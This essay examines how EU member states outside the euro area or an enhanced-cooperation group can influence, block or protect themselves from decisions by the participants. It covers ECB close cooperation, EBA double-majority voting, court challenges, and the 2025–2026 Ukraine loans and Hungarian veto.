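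Separate councils become awkward when a state wants to take part in only some of the ECB's work. Since 2014 the ECB has supervised the euro area's most important banks, generally including any with assets above €30 billion. Schammo explains in *Differentiated Integration and the Single Supervisory Mechanism* that a state outside the euro can join this system of supervision by entering into "close cooperation" with the ECB. The ECB's legal acts do not bind non-euro states directly, so it supervises banks in a cooperating state by instructing the national supervisor.

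The EU treaties reserve seats on the ECB's Governing Council for the euro states, and an ordinary EU law cannot give anyone else a seat. The Council of the EU's 2013 regulation on banking supervision worked around this by creating a Supervisory Board, where every participating state's supervisor has one vote, whether or not the state uses the euro. The board also has a chair, a vice-chair and four representatives of the ECB, and it takes most decisions by simple majority.

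The board prepares complete draft decisions, which take effect unless the Governing Council objects within ten working days, or within 48 hours in an emergency. A non-euro state can vote on a draft in the board, but not on whether the Governing Council should object to it. To compensate, the regulation gives such a state several rights.

Suppose Sweden entered close cooperation and the board, against Sweden's vote, proposed to make a large Swedish bank hold more capital. Sweden could send its objections to the Governing Council within five working days. The Governing Council would then have five working days to decide and would have to explain its decision in writing. If the Governing Council approved the proposal anyway, Sweden could ask the ECB to end the close cooperation immediately, and the decision would not bind Sweden.

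Sweden could also contest an objection by the Governing Council to a board draft that Sweden supported. The Governing Council would then have 30 days to confirm or withdraw its objection. If it confirmed the objection, Sweden could declare that it would not be bound by any amended decision that followed, and the ECB would then consider whether to suspend or end the cooperation.

A state can also leave without a dispute once three years have passed since it joined. It must then wait three years before re-entering close cooperation. The ECB can end the arrangement too, after a warning, if the national supervisor fails to follow its instructions.

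A euro state has no such right to leave. If the board and the Governing Council impose a decision that Germany dislikes, Germany has to accept it or go to court. On paper, a non-euro state is therefore better protected against an unwelcome decision, even though it has less say in making one. But if it left over one bank, it would lose its vote on the supervision of all the others, so it would probably leave only in a serious conflict.

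How much influence the right to leave gives a state also depends on why it joined close cooperation. Bulgaria and Croatia joined in October 2020, while preparing to adopt the euro. Leaving would have endangered that goal, so a threat to leave would not have been very convincing. They gained a vote on the Governing Council only by adopting the currency, Croatia in 2023 and Bulgaria in 2026. A state with no plans to adopt the euro could threaten to leave more credibly, but it would have no prospect of voting on the Governing Council, which makes the final decision.

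## Can participants outvote the outsiders on matters that bind everyone?

Most EU law applies to all 27 member states, and all 27 vote on it in the Council. A rule on how much capital banks must hold, for example, binds Swedish banks as well as German ones. But the euro states' finance ministers could agree at their Eurogroup meetings to vote the same way. This would be caucusing, in which participants vote as a bloc, on a position agreed in advance, on matters that concern every member. The outsiders could still vote, but they could no longer change the result.

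### The arithmetic of a euro bloc

The 21 euro states make up 78% of the EU's members and have 79% of its population, well above the 55% and 65% that an ordinary law needs. They can therefore pass a law without any outside votes, even if six of their own members don't support it, as long as those six have no more than 64.7 million people between them.

The six outsiders have 93.6 million people, or 20.7% of the EU's population. To block a law they need either more than 35% of the population or 13 states, so they cannot do it alone. Support from Germany or France would be enough. With Italy they would still fall slightly short and would need another state, such as Austria.

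Countries outside the euro used to be in a stronger position. In 2015 there were nine of them, including Britain, with about a third of the EU's population. One ally the size of Belgium would have given them a blocking minority. Since then Britain has left the EU, and Croatia and Bulgaria have adopted the euro.

On some matters, such as taxation and the EU's long-term budget, the Council decides unanimously, so every outsider has a veto. On other matters, the 21 euro states have enough votes to outvote the outsiders, but they would have to agree with one another. Germany and Italy, for instance, often disagree about banks and public debt.

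### Whom do negotiators work with?

The Council's voting record cannot settle this question, because most of the bargaining happens before the vote. A unanimous vote may follow a compromise the outsiders helped write, or a deal they accepted because they saw no point in resisting. Researchers have therefore asked the negotiators whom they work with.

The idea that outsiders lose influence was common in the early years of the euro. During Sweden's 2003 referendum campaign, Gunnar Lund, the deputy finance minister, guaranteed that Sweden would lose influence in agriculture, the environment and every other policy field if it voted "no". The reasoning was that other governments would regard Sweden as a free-rider and avoid working with it.

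Naurin and Lindahl (2009), in *Out in the Cold?*, tested this prediction with telephone interviews of 618 national representatives in 2003, 2006 and 2009. The representatives sat in Council committees and working groups that dealt with subjects from farming to foreign policy. More than 80% of the people approached took part each time. The interviewers mainly asked which member states the representatives cooperated with most often to develop a common position. The first country a respondent named received ten points, the second nine, and so on. A country's "network capital" was its average score from the other countries' representatives.

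Britain, Denmark and Sweden, the three states that had chosen to stay out of the euro, all ranked high. Britain was at the top with Germany and France, far ahead of Italy. Sweden came fourth in all three surveys and Denmark was close behind, both ahead of the similarly sized euro states Austria, Finland and Ireland. In 2003, Sweden had more than twice Austria's score even counting only answers from euro states, so the result did not depend on the three outsiders naming one another.

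In 2003 the researchers also asked directly whether staying out of the euro affected cooperation. Of 129 respondents, 102 said it made no difference. But in the Economic Policy Committee only three out of ten gave that answer, and five of the others said it mattered only on euro questions. Representatives of euro states on that committee still named Britain and Denmark more often than their colleagues elsewhere did.

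These results are strong evidence against a general punishment for staying out, but weaker evidence against caucusing, because a Finnish official may consult Sweden regularly and still follow the euro states' line when the two conflict. Naurin and Lindahl also cite studies that compare governments' initial positions with the final laws. The three outsiders did about as well as comparable euro states, but a government with moderate views can score well in such studies without influencing anyone.

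All this evidence predates the euro area's debt crisis and Britain's departure. Johansson, Larsson and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Cooperation in the Council of the EU* (2023), using surveys from 2015, 2018 and 2021. They measured how often each state's representatives named each other state, which gave 2,214 ties, and looked for characteristics that predicted a strong tie. Euro membership made no significant difference, even in the 2021 survey alone. Sweden, Denmark and Poland ranked fourth, fifth and sixth that year, behind Germany, France and the Netherlands.

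The survey can detect a real loss of standing, as it did when Britain lost more than half of its network capital between 2015 and 2018, after its voters chose to leave the EU. But its estimate of the euro's effect is not very precise. The margin of error is wide enough that euro membership could add about one percentage point to the strength of a tie. That would be a noticeable advantage, since each tie would have a strength of 3.7% if respondents had spread their answers evenly.

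Other characteristics predict cooperation better. Representatives work more with geographical neighbours and with states whose tax and welfare systems resemble their own. *Explaining Cooperation in the Council of the EU* (Johansson, 2021) found that governments' views on European integration and on cultural questions did not explain cooperation in 2015 but did in 2018. Euro members differ from one another in these respects. Finland has more reason to work with Sweden than with Greece on many subjects, and as long as that is true, the 21 will find it hard to vote as a bloc on ordinary law.

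### Denmark and Britain during the debt crisis

The political scientist Rebecca Adler-Nissen interviewed British and Danish diplomats about how they coped with their countries' opt-outs. According to Naurin and Lindahl, she concluded in a 2008 study that the two countries were marginalised because other governments considered opt-outs inappropriate, and that this marginalisation spread to other policy fields. Her later work was less gloomy. According to Schilin's *United in distinctiveness* (2024), Adler-Nissen found in 2009 that British and Danish officials stayed involved in the Council's work on justice and home affairs despite their opt-outs. In a 2014 book, she described Danish officials as keen to make up for staying out of the euro by being cooperative.

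Schilin studied the period when caucusing was most likely. Between 2010 and 2012, the euro states' finance officials were in contact almost daily, often late into the night, because they feared the currency would collapse. Schilin conducted 39 interviews with people who had worked on the crisis between 2010 and 2015, and compared them with ministers' memoirs and interviews from another research project.

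They described something close to caucusing, in which euro states reached political agreements in the Eurogroup and its working group, then relied on them when negotiating legislation with the outsiders in ECOFIN and its preparatory committee. The outsiders usually got a briefing of 10 to 15 minutes, from which they learned little more than they had from the press conference. Their ministers started meeting for dinner the evening before ECOFIN to share what they had heard, but they rarely reached a common position because they disagreed too much among themselves.

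But the euro states included some outsiders more than others. During negotiations on the banking union, under which the ECB supervises large banks, Danish and Swedish officials consulted weekly with members of the Eurogroup Working Group. Swedish officials also attended some of the group's meetings to share what they had learned from their own banking crisis in the 1990s. British and Polish officials had much less access. Poland's finance minister joined one Eurogroup telephone conference in July 2011, while Poland held the Council presidency, but the euro states left him out of the meetings that followed.

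Schilin attributes the difference to conduct. Euro-area officials expected everyone to argue about the merits of a policy and work towards consensus, and they thought the Danes and Swedes did so. They complained that the British defended their own banks and that the Poles held up new budget rules over the peculiarities of Poland's pension system.

This explanation is plausible, but Denmark and Sweden also agreed with Germany, the Netherlands and Finland on most questions of budgets and banking, and countries find it easier to seem constructive when they want roughly what the others want. Schilin acknowledges that shared views probably helped, but doubts that they were the main reason. Interviews conducted years later cannot reliably separate the effect of shared views from that of constructive behaviour. If shared views mattered more, informal access protects outsiders poorly, because they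 will lose it when they disagree with the participants, which is when they most need it.

The surveys and the interviews are compatible because the surveys cover everyday work across the Council, where the euro hardly matters, while the interviews cover a few bodies in an emergency. So the euro states probably do not caucus on most laws, but have when they thought the currency was in danger. Some of the laws they wrote then, including those on banks, also affected the outsiders.

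### The double majority at the European Banking Authority

Outsiders gained their strongest formal protection in banking. The European Banking Authority (EBA) is an EU agency that drafts detailed rules for banks in all 27 member states and can settle disputes between national supervisors. The head of each national supervisor has one vote on its board. When the euro states agreed on joint supervision in 2012, Britain and other outsiders feared that the participants would start voting together in the EBA.

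The outsiders' fear of being outvoted was reasonable, because the European Commission assumed in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) that the ECB would coordinate the euro states' position in the agency. According to Schammo, the final law gave the ECB neither this task nor a vote.

In 2013 the EU therefore gave the agency a double majority of participants and outsiders. *Participants* here are the states in the joint supervision system, and at the end of 2026 these are the 21 euro states. The details are in *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which the EU revised in 2019:

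- Technical standards, guidelines, recommendations and the budget need the usual 55% of states and 65% of population, plus a simple majority of the participants present and a simple majority of the outsiders present.
- Decisions in an emergency need a simple majority of the whole board, including a simple majority of each group.
- Decisions that a supervisor has broken EU law, or that settle a dispute, go to a written vote lasting eight working days. They pass unless a simple majority of either group objects. If three members object to using a written vote, the board discusses the decision and can adopt it only with a simple majority of each group.

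The outsiders also have at least two of the six elected seats on the management board, which prepares the agency's work. The board decides by simple majority, so two seats give them information and a voice but no veto.

In 2014, ten of the EU's 28 members were outside the euro, so five outsiders could block a draft standard. At the end of 2026, only six outsiders remain. If all six vote, a draft needs the support of four, so three can block it. Denmark, Hungary and Sweden, with about 6% of the EU's population, could stop a standard that the other 24 states support.

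Abstentions can further reduce the number of outsiders needed to block a decision. The European Banking Authority's *Decision on Rules of Procedure of the Board of Supervisors* (2020) defines a simple majority as more votes for a proposal than against it, not counting abstentions. If two of six outsiders abstain and two vote in favour, the other two can vote against and block a decision that needs a simple majority of each group.

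Three outsiders can also stop a decision in a dispute between supervisors. Blocking it in a written vote would normally take four objections from the outsiders, but any three members can demand a discussion instead. The decision then needs a majority of the six outsiders, which it can't get if three vote against it.

Once four or fewer outsiders remain, a special clause requires decisions on breaches of law and on disputes to have a simple majority of the whole board and the vote of at least one outsider. The clause does not cover standards, guidelines, the budget or emergencies. The table shows how many outsiders it takes to block a decision if everyone votes and the board discusses the matter.

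| Outsiders remaining | Needed to block a standard | Needed to block a decision on a breach or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If two more states join, the outsiders will have much less power over breaches and disputes, because it will take all four remaining outsiders to block a decision. They will have more power over standards, because two will be enough to block one. If only one outsider remains, it will have a veto over both. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2012)512* (2013), the Commission must review the voting rules when the number of outsiders reaches four. But it only has to report on them, and changing them would take a new law.

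### Is the double majority worth its cost?

Schammo thinks the double majority was a mistake because it gave up some of the benefit of moving to majority voting. The committees of national supervisors that preceded the EBA originally decided by consensus, and the EU introduced majority voting because consensus risked deadlock and weak compromises. The EBA started with simple majorities for most decisions, which helped it function. Andrea Enria, then the agency's chair, warned in 2013 that protecting national interests could prevent European decisions when they were most needed.

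Schammo also argues that ministers in the Council are supposed to defend their countries, but the members of an expert agency's board, such as the EBA's, have a legal duty to act in the interest of the EU as a whole. A rule that counts them as two opposing camps makes little sense if they follow that duty. But he concedes that they are often unlikely to. They run national authorities and answer to national parliaments, so they have reasons to put national interests first.

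For breaches of law and disputes, the European Commission had proposed a less drastic safeguard than a veto for each group. A panel of three, including at least one member from an outsider state, would have prepared each decision. The decision would have taken effect unless it was rejected by a board majority that included at least three votes from each group. Neither group could have stopped the panel by itself, so the euro states could not have shielded one of their own supervisors. The Commission presented this as a way to avoid paralysing the agency, but governments and the European Parliament preferred to give each group a veto.

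Schammo would add independent, full-time members to the board. They would have no national authority to defend and would be more likely to care about the agency's success. This might improve decisions, but it would not reassure an outsider that expects to disagree with the majority, because independent members could honestly conclude that the euro states were right every time.

He also finds problems with simpler remedies. A ban on caucusing would be hard to enforce, and states with the same interests may legitimately vote the same way. Letting the minority adopt its own version of a standard would avoid deadlock but break up the common rulebook that the agency exists to write.

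Schammo was writing as the rules came into use, so he argues from incentives, not from a record of blocked decisions. A deadlock over standards would also do limited damage, because the Commission formally adopts them and may write one itself if the agency misses its deadline. Emergencies are more worrying, since three supervisors can stop the agency from acting and no other body can easily do its work in time.

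On balance, the double majority does what the outsiders wanted, because the participants cannot impose a standard in the EBA without persuading some of them. With ten outsiders, this was a reasonable concession to keep all the supervisors in one agency. The rule becomes harder to defend as the number of outsiders falls. The EU should have written the special clause to cover every kind of decision, because otherwise one remaining outsider could hold up the agency's budget.

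### The British settlement of 2016

Britain wanted similar protection in the Council. In February 2016, before its referendum on leaving the EU, David Cameron's government negotiated a settlement with the other member states that partly covered relations with the euro area. The governments agreed not to discriminate on the basis of a country's currency and confirmed that emergency measures to protect the euro would not cost the outsiders money. In return, the outsiders promised not to obstruct closer integration among the euro states.

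The voting part would have given Britain a way to delay a law and draw attention to it, but no veto. A single state outside the banking union could have objected to a law that the Council was about to adopt by qualified majority, if it explained how the law broke these principles. The Council would then have had to discuss the matter and do what it could, within a reasonable time, to find a solution. After that, it could have voted as usual.

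The settlement was to take effect only if Britain told the Council that it had decided to stay in the EU. British voters chose to leave on 23 June 2016 and the arrangement lapsed, so nobody can say how well it would have worked. It would have made caucusing more embarrassing, since the euro states would have had to defend a prearranged position in front of everyone. It would also have caused less deadlock than the double majority, though an outsider could have used it repeatedly to delay decisions.

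The six outsiders can together delay a law, though they cannot block it. Under a Council decision whose present thresholds date from April 2017, a group of states can demand further discussion if it has at least 55% of the population needed for a blocking minority. That is about 87 million people, and the outsiders have 93.6 million. But they would need Poland and all or nearly all of the others to agree, and Schilin's account of their dinners suggests that this would not happen often.

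### Going to court

Outsiders can also challenge a decision after the participants have made it, but the results of Britain's two challenges show that this protection is narrow.

In 2011 the ECB published a policy requiring large clearing houses that handled securities in euros to be based in the euro area. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a security and bears the loss if one of them fails to pay. Much of this business was in London, so the policy threatened to move it. Britain argued that the policy discriminated against firms outside the euro area and that the ECB had no power to adopt it.

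In March 2015 the General Court annulled the requirement. It accepted the argument that the ECB's powers covered payment systems but not the clearing of securities, and did not decide whether the policy was discriminatory. Britain kept the business, but the case took more than three years and established no general right for outsiders. The judges also noted that the ECB could ask for its statute to be changed. Parliament and the Council can make that change by the ordinary procedure, in which all member states vote in the Council by qualified majority. The euro states have enough votes to reach that majority alone.

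The other case concerned enhanced cooperation. In January 2013 the Council authorised 11 states, including Germany and France, to introduce a tax on financial transactions. Under the Commission's draft, two banks in London that traded a German company's shares would have owed the tax to Germany. Britain argued that this violated its rights as a non-participant under Article 327.

The Court of Justice dismissed the case in April 2014. The Council had only given the 11 states permission to proceed, and the judges held that Britain was really objecting to features of a tax that did not exist yet. Britain could sue again if the participants adopted one. An outsider therefore cannot use Article 327 to stop a subset from starting because of what it might do later. By the time the outsider can sue over the content, the participants have usually finished negotiating.

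Article 327 may still have influenced the negotiations. In September 2013 the Council's legal service concluded that taxing some institutions outside the 11 states would violate it, but the Commission disagreed. The participants then failed for more than a decade to agree on a tax, mainly because they could not settle what to tax and how to share the revenue, so Article 327 explains little of that failure.

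The two cases did not deadlock the participants. An outsider that relies on the courts bears most of the burden itself, because it faces years of uncertainty and may lose on a point that has little to do with its complaint.

### The Greek bridging loan of 2015

The last protection concerned money. In July 2015 Greece needed to repay the ECB and the International Monetary Fund, and the euro states were still negotiating a new rescue programme. Their own rescue fund could not pay in time, so they turned to the European Financial Stabilisation Mechanism, an older fund that borrows against the EU's budget. All 28 member states paid into that budget, so British and Czech taxpayers could have lost money if Greece defaulted.

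The outsiders had worried about this kind of decision. Loans from the fund needed only a qualified majority, so no outsider had a veto. Britain also believed it had an understanding from 2010 that the EU would not use the fund again to rescue a euro state.

The outsiders asked for a guarantee, and it was agreed that profits the ECB had made on Greek government bonds would secure their share of the risk. On 17 July, four days after the euro states' leaders had agreed to negotiate a new programme, the Council approved a loan of €7.16 billion for up to three months. In August it changed the fund's rules permanently. The fund may now lend to a euro state only if legally binding arrangements ensure immediate and full compensation for the outsiders for any loss. Greece repaid the loan on 20 August, so nobody had to use the guarantee.

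Britain lost some goodwill by asking for the guarantee. Years later, officials from euro states described the request to Schilin as an example of Britain holding up urgent decisions. But the request delayed the loan by a few days at most, and Greece received the money in time to pay the ECB.

This guarantee compares well with the double majority. The participants could still act quickly, and the outsiders did not need to control the decision because the participants had agreed to cover their possible losses. Such a guarantee requires that people can measure the loss and that somebody can pay for it, as with a loan. If a banking rule gradually moves business from Stockholm to Frankfurt, nobody can say how much of the loss is due to the rule, so for decisions like that the outsiders still depend on votes or on allies among the participants.

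## Where can non-participants still block the subset?

Outsiders have no vote on the rules that a subset makes for itself. In the EU, however, they vote on whether the subset may form, and often on whether it may use money that belongs to all 27 members. A group that wants to use enhanced cooperation may therefore need three votes, on authorisation, on the adoption of its rules and on the use of shared resources. A single outsider can rarely block authorisation, but it can often block the use of shared resources.

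### Permission to form a group

Under Article 329 in *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*, states that want to go ahead send the Commission a request describing the scope and aims of their cooperation. The Commission may turn the request into a proposal, or decline and explain why. The European Parliament must then consent before the Council can authorise the group. Article 329 sets no special majority, so the Council decides by the ordinary qualified majority of all 27 states.

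The authorisation vote gives outsiders real power over a small group and almost none over a large one. Nine states can found a group, but authorisation takes 15 votes, so a group of nine needs the votes of at least six states that don't want to join. The 24 states that wanted to lend money to Ukraine in December 2025 had 94% of the EU's population and could authorise themselves. Foreign policy is an exception, because the Council must authorise a group unanimously and any outsider can veto it.

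The treaties don't define the "reasonable period" after which the Council may give up on an agreement among all members. It gave up after 16 days on the Ukraine loan and after almost four years on rules for recognising parenthood. In *EU support for Ukraine for 2026–2027*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Peters, Przetacznik and Maes (2026) count the loan as only the fifth successful use of enhanced cooperation since the procedure began in 1999.

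A non-participating state that later wants a vote on the group's rules can join, usually without the participants' approval. The Commission has four months to confirm that the state meets the conditions for joining. The participants vote on its entry only if the Commission has twice found that it does not meet them and the state appeals to the Council.

### Who pays, and who controls the budget

Under Article 332, the participants pay all costs except administrative ones unless all 27 states agree otherwise. In the Ukraine case, the 24 participating states pay the interest on the loan, while the budget of all 27 pays for the officials who manage the loan.

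Article 332 settles who bears a cost, but it does not give a group that pays its own costs access to the common budget. The EU's long-term budget, formally the multiannual financial framework, sets ceilings on spending for seven years. Under Article 312 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council can change it only by unanimity. A subset that wants to borrow against this budget beyond the existing ceilings therefore needs every outsider's vote, even if no outsider will pay anything.

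### The €90 billion loan

On 3 December 2025 the Commission proposed a "reparations loan" to Ukraine, based on Russian central bank assets frozen in the EU. Peters and colleagues report that the plan failed to win consensus because Belgium feared the legal and financial consequences and wanted the other states to share the risk without limit.

On 18 December 2025 the EU's leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, which the EU would borrow on the capital markets. The guarantee for the debt would be the EU budget's "headroom", the difference between the most the EU may require its members to pay and the most it plans to spend. The leaders also agreed that the guarantee would not affect the financial obligations of Czechia, Hungary or Slovakia (European Council, 2025).

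The other 24 states asked the Commission for authorisation two days later. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising enhanced cooperation on the establishment of a Loan* (2026) records that on 19 December the national ambassadors had already identified the need for both an authorised group and unanimous agreement to change the long-term budget. So the governments knew from the start that each of the three non-participating states could later veto the budget change.

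The loan needed four legal acts, with different voters and majorities.

| Act | Gate | Who votes in the Council | Majority | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision authorising the group | Authorisation | All 27 | Qualified majority | Ambassadors approved it on 9 January; Parliament consented on 21 January |
| Regulation setting the loan's terms | Adoption of rules | 24 participants | Qualified majority | Adopted on 24 February |
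| Amendment of the Ukraine Facility, an existing aid programme that pays out part of the loan | Shared resources | All 27 | Qualified majority | Adopted on 24 February |
| Amendment of the long-term budget | Shared resources | All 27 | Unanimity | Blocked in February, approved on 23 April |

Peters and colleagues date the adoption of the loan regulation to 23 February, but the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) places it at a meeting on 24 February. The governments had planned to complete the whole package that day, the fourth anniversary of Russia's full-scale invasion. The Parliament had approved all the texts, and only the budget amendment was still missing.

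### Who blocked the guarantee?

Hungary certainly cast a veto, but it is less clear whether Slovakia did too, because two versions of the same parliamentary briefing differ. Peters and colleagues name only Hungary in the PDF dated March 2026, but name both Hungary and Slovakia in the undated web version. Vysotska and Protz (2026), relying on a correspondent in Brussels, name only Hungary in *Council of the EU approves two acts for €90bn Ukraine loan*. Slovakia had the same grievance and may well have supported Hungary, but one version of one briefing is weak evidence that it cast its own veto.

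Hungary vetoed the loan over a grievance unrelated to its terms. Russian oil had stopped flowing to Hungary and Slovakia through the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine. Liboreiro reports in *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto* that Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, had endorsed the loan in December and secured an exemption from its costs. He made the pipeline dispute a theme of his re-election campaign, and other EU leaders accused him of trying to "blackmail" them.

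Orbán lost the election to Péter Magyar. On 21 April Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, announced that workers had repaired the pipeline. The ambassadors began the approval procedure the next day, no government objected, and the budget amendment passed on 23 April.

It is uncertain whether the veto got Hungary its oil back. The change of government also helped to end the deadlock, and Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, had put the loan on the ambassadors' agenda before Zelenskyy's announcement. The delay for Ukraine is clearer. The Commission had hoped to make the first payment in April, but when the veto ended, Zelenskyy expected it in May or June.

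### How the three outsiders get their money back

Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia keep paying into the EU budget as usual, and the EU then refunds their share of the loan's costs, which are the interest and any payment the EU must make under the guarantee. Each country's refund depends on the size of its economy, and the participants finance it. The Council's authorising decision bases the refund on Article 11 of a 2014 regulation about how member states pay their contributions.

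Piotr Serafin, the EU's budget commissioner, estimated that servicing the debt would cost about €1 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year from 2028. A non-participant with 2% of the EU's national income would get back €60 million of a €3 billion bill. According to the European Parliament's *Amending the multiannual financial framework for the years 2021 to 2027*, the amended budget includes a special instrument that may be used only for these costs, and only after the EU has looked for money elsewhere in the budget.

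The refunds may have to continue for a long time. Ukraine pays no interest and has to repay the €90 billion only if it receives reparations from Russia, which Moscow refuses to pay. The Commission maintains that it could use the frozen Russian assets to repay the loan instead. The existing long-term budget ends in 2027, so the governments will again have to agree unanimously on how the next one will cover the interest.

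A state that joins the 24 later pays its share of the costs from the day it joins. It must also help guarantee everything the EU has lent since the start, so it cannot reduce its risk by waiting.

### The €45 billion loan

In November 2026 Zelenskyy said Ukraine would need €115 billion in outside finance in 2027. The Commission proposed lending €45 billion on top of what remained of the first loan. Eyal (2026) explains in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* that 24 states could approve this loan too, but that its guarantee again needed the agreement of all 27.

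Bulgaria was one of the 24 states behind the first loan. But on 18 November, The Irish Times' *Von der Leyen confident all EU members will back €45bn loan* (2026) reported that Bulgaria, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia did not intend to take part. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split the loan into up to €25 billion of military aid and up to €20 billion of other support to win over governments that objected to paying for weapons.

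On 26 November Bulgaria's prime minister, Rumen Radev, agreed to join only the non-military part of the EU loan to Ukraine. "No money from Bulgaria for weapons," he said, according to The News International's *Bulgaria backs €45 billion EU loan to Ukraine with a caveat* (2026). He wanted Bulgaria's contribution to go mainly to the areas of Ukraine where ethnic Bulgarians live.

António Costa, the president of the European Council, said after the summit that 24 states supported the proposal. His count included Bulgaria, which refuses to pay for arms purchases, so only 23 states were willing to finance all of it. If the Council put the arms purchases and the rest of the proposal into one regulation, Bulgaria could vote on both. Two regulations, one with 24 participants and one with 23, would limit each vote to the states that pay for that part.

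The other difficulty came from Germany, a participant. Its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, insisted that all 27 states take part, and made his agreement to the next long-term budget depend on it. That budget, €1.78 trillion for 2028 to 2034, also needs unanimity, so Germany can veto it. According to B.T.'s *Kun 24 EU-lande stiller sig bag Ukraine-lån på topmøde* (2026), Merz hinted that states outside the loan should not expect large payments from the EU budget, which funds poorer regions in all four reluctant states.

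This time an outsider, Slovakia's prime minister Robert Fico, complained of "blackmail" and argued that every country should be free to choose its own form of solidarity with Ukraine. He also denied that the money was really a loan, since he expects Russia never to pay the reparations on which repayment depends. Magyar, who is friendlier to Ukraine than Orbán was, said Hungary's finances were too fragile for anything beyond humanitarian aid. Andrej Babiš, the Czech prime minister, complained that the proposed long-term budget would leave his country €3.2 billion worse off, and refused to approve another loan until it got that money back.

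The summit ended on 27 November without a deal on the loan or the budget, and the leaders planned to return to both in mid-December. Eyal considers Merz's demand the immediate cause of the failure. This is plausible because a year earlier the three outsiders had accepted a loan in return for an exemption, and Merz was now refusing to offer one. But Babiš wanted more than an exemption, so the Czech veto might have remained even if Germany had agreed to one.

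EU law gives outsiders little protection from such pressure. Article 327 protects only their rights, and no state has a right to a particular share of a budget that the members have yet to agree on. Article 328 requires participants to promote participation by as many states as possible, though presumably by persuasion. The rule that gave Hungary power over the 24 can therefore also give a participant power over the outsiders, and a large contributor such as Germany has more to threaten them with.

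### The recognition of parenthood

A subset that needs little common money can avoid most of these problems. In December 2022 the Commission proposed that every member state recognise parenthood established in any other. EU law already requires this for some purposes, such as the right to move between countries, but not for others, such as inheritance or a parent's authority over medical treatment and schooling. The Brussels Times' *EU nations divided on parenthood rules as 9 states signal own pact* (2026) reports that about two million children might be affected.

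Cross-border family law requires unanimity. NewsIreland.EU's *Ireland leads majority on parenthood rights* (2026) reports that Hungary, Romania and Poland were among the states that blocked the parenthood proposal because they do not give same-sex couples equal parental rights. On 4 December 2026 the ministers formally recorded that they could not agree unanimously. According to the Council of the EU's *Recognition of parenthood* (2026), this opens the way for a smaller group.

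The interested states must still request authorisation, and outsiders will vote on it. But Hungary, Romania and Poland have only about 14% of the EU's population, so they would need many allies to stop the group. A senior diplomat told NewsIreland.EU that the number of supportive states was well above the minimum of nine. If fewer than 15 states are in the group, some outsiders will have to vote in favour, which they may be willing to do for a law that won't bind them.

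When the participants vote on the rules themselves, each will have a veto, but under Article 333 they can agree unanimously to decide by qualified majority. That would stop a state from joining later and using its veto to prevent further changes.

The shared-resources gate hardly matters here. The proposed rules determine which country's courts have jurisdiction and which country's law applies, and existing courts and registries can carry them out. Apart from the institutions' administrative costs, the group would probably have little to pay for, and it would have no reason to borrow against the EU budget.

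Hungary, Romania and Poland could prevent a law for the whole EU, but they probably cannot prevent one that binds only the states that want it. Their refusal will still affect families, because Poland will not have to apply the group's rules to a couple who move there from Portugal with their child.

### Is the veto hostage-taking or fair protection?

There is a strong case for calling Hungary's veto hostage-taking. Orbán had agreed to the loan, Hungary was exempt from its costs, and his complaint concerned an oil pipeline. He also used the veto when the rest of the package was ready and Ukraine urgently needed the money, which gave him more leverage. According to Ukrinform's *Results of discussions on Ukraine at European Council*, Costa insisted during the deadlock that all leaders honour the commitment the 27 had made in December.

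The exemption may even have made the veto easier to use. Compensation removes an outsider's main reason to object, because the outsider doesn't pay if the loan goes ahead. But it also leaves the outsider with little to lose if it blocks the loan for some other purpose, whereas a participant would lose something it wants.

There is also a serious argument for the veto, because the outsiders' budget contributions back the debt. Fasone, a scholar of public law, describes the EU and national budgets as deeply intertwined. If the EU had to repay €90 billion itself, the outsiders would depend on refunds promised by leaders who might have left office decades earlier. The Council can amend the refund regulation by qualified majority, although Article 332 would still require the participants to bear the cost.

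Refunds also do not cover every loss. While headroom guarantees a loan to Ukraine, it cannot guarantee another loan, including one an outsider might need in its own emergency. All 27 members own this borrowing capacity, so it is reasonable for all 27 to have some say in how much of it a subset may use.

The veto protected the outsiders in December 2025. The 24 needed their votes on the budget, so the three states were in a strong position to demand an exemption. By February Hungary had that protection and was using the veto for something else, which can fairly be called "hostage-taking". Magyar's objection in November 2026 was different because he was resisting a demand that Hungary pay. If the 24 offered him another exemption with reliable refunds, he would have much less reason to withhold his vote.

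The 24 could have argued that Hungary was breaking its duty under Article 327 not to impede them. Hungary could have answered that the budget amendment was a separate law, on which every state has a vote under the treaties and need not give reasons. That answer is partly persuasive, and a court case would probably have lasted much longer than the two-month veto anyway.

A better safeguard would be to give outsiders binding compensation and let the Council approve the guarantee by qualified majority, much as the EU did with the 2015 Greek bridging loan. Article 312 allows the European Council to move decisions on the long-term budget to qualified majority, but only by unanimity. The outsiders, who know after 2026 how valuable their veto is, would have to agree to give it up.

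The 24 participants could also guarantee a loan themselves, which would not require Hungary's vote. Under the Commission's package of 3 December 2025, willing states would provide national guarantees for the reparations loan if the Council did not amend the budget. But the Council's authorising decision records that some governments made the backing of the EU budget a condition of their support. National guarantees would probably take longer to arrange because some parliaments would have to approve them, and the loan might carry a higher interest rate.

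## Why do all members of the European Parliament vote on rules that bind only some states?

In September 2011 the European Parliament approved a regulation that lets the Council fine euro states for breaking the EU's budget rules. Ministers from the ten states then outside the euro had no vote on it in the Council, but members of the Parliament elected in those states voted on it, although the fines did not apply to their countries.

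Some treaty articles take away ministers' votes, but none do the same to members of the Parliament. When the Parliament adopts a law jointly with the Council, all 720 members may vote, even if the law concerns only the euro area or an enhanced cooperation. This makes little difference on subjects where the Parliament has little power. On the recognition of parenthood, for example, the participating governments only have to consult it, unless they agree unanimously to make it a joint lawmaker.

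### Whom do the members represent?

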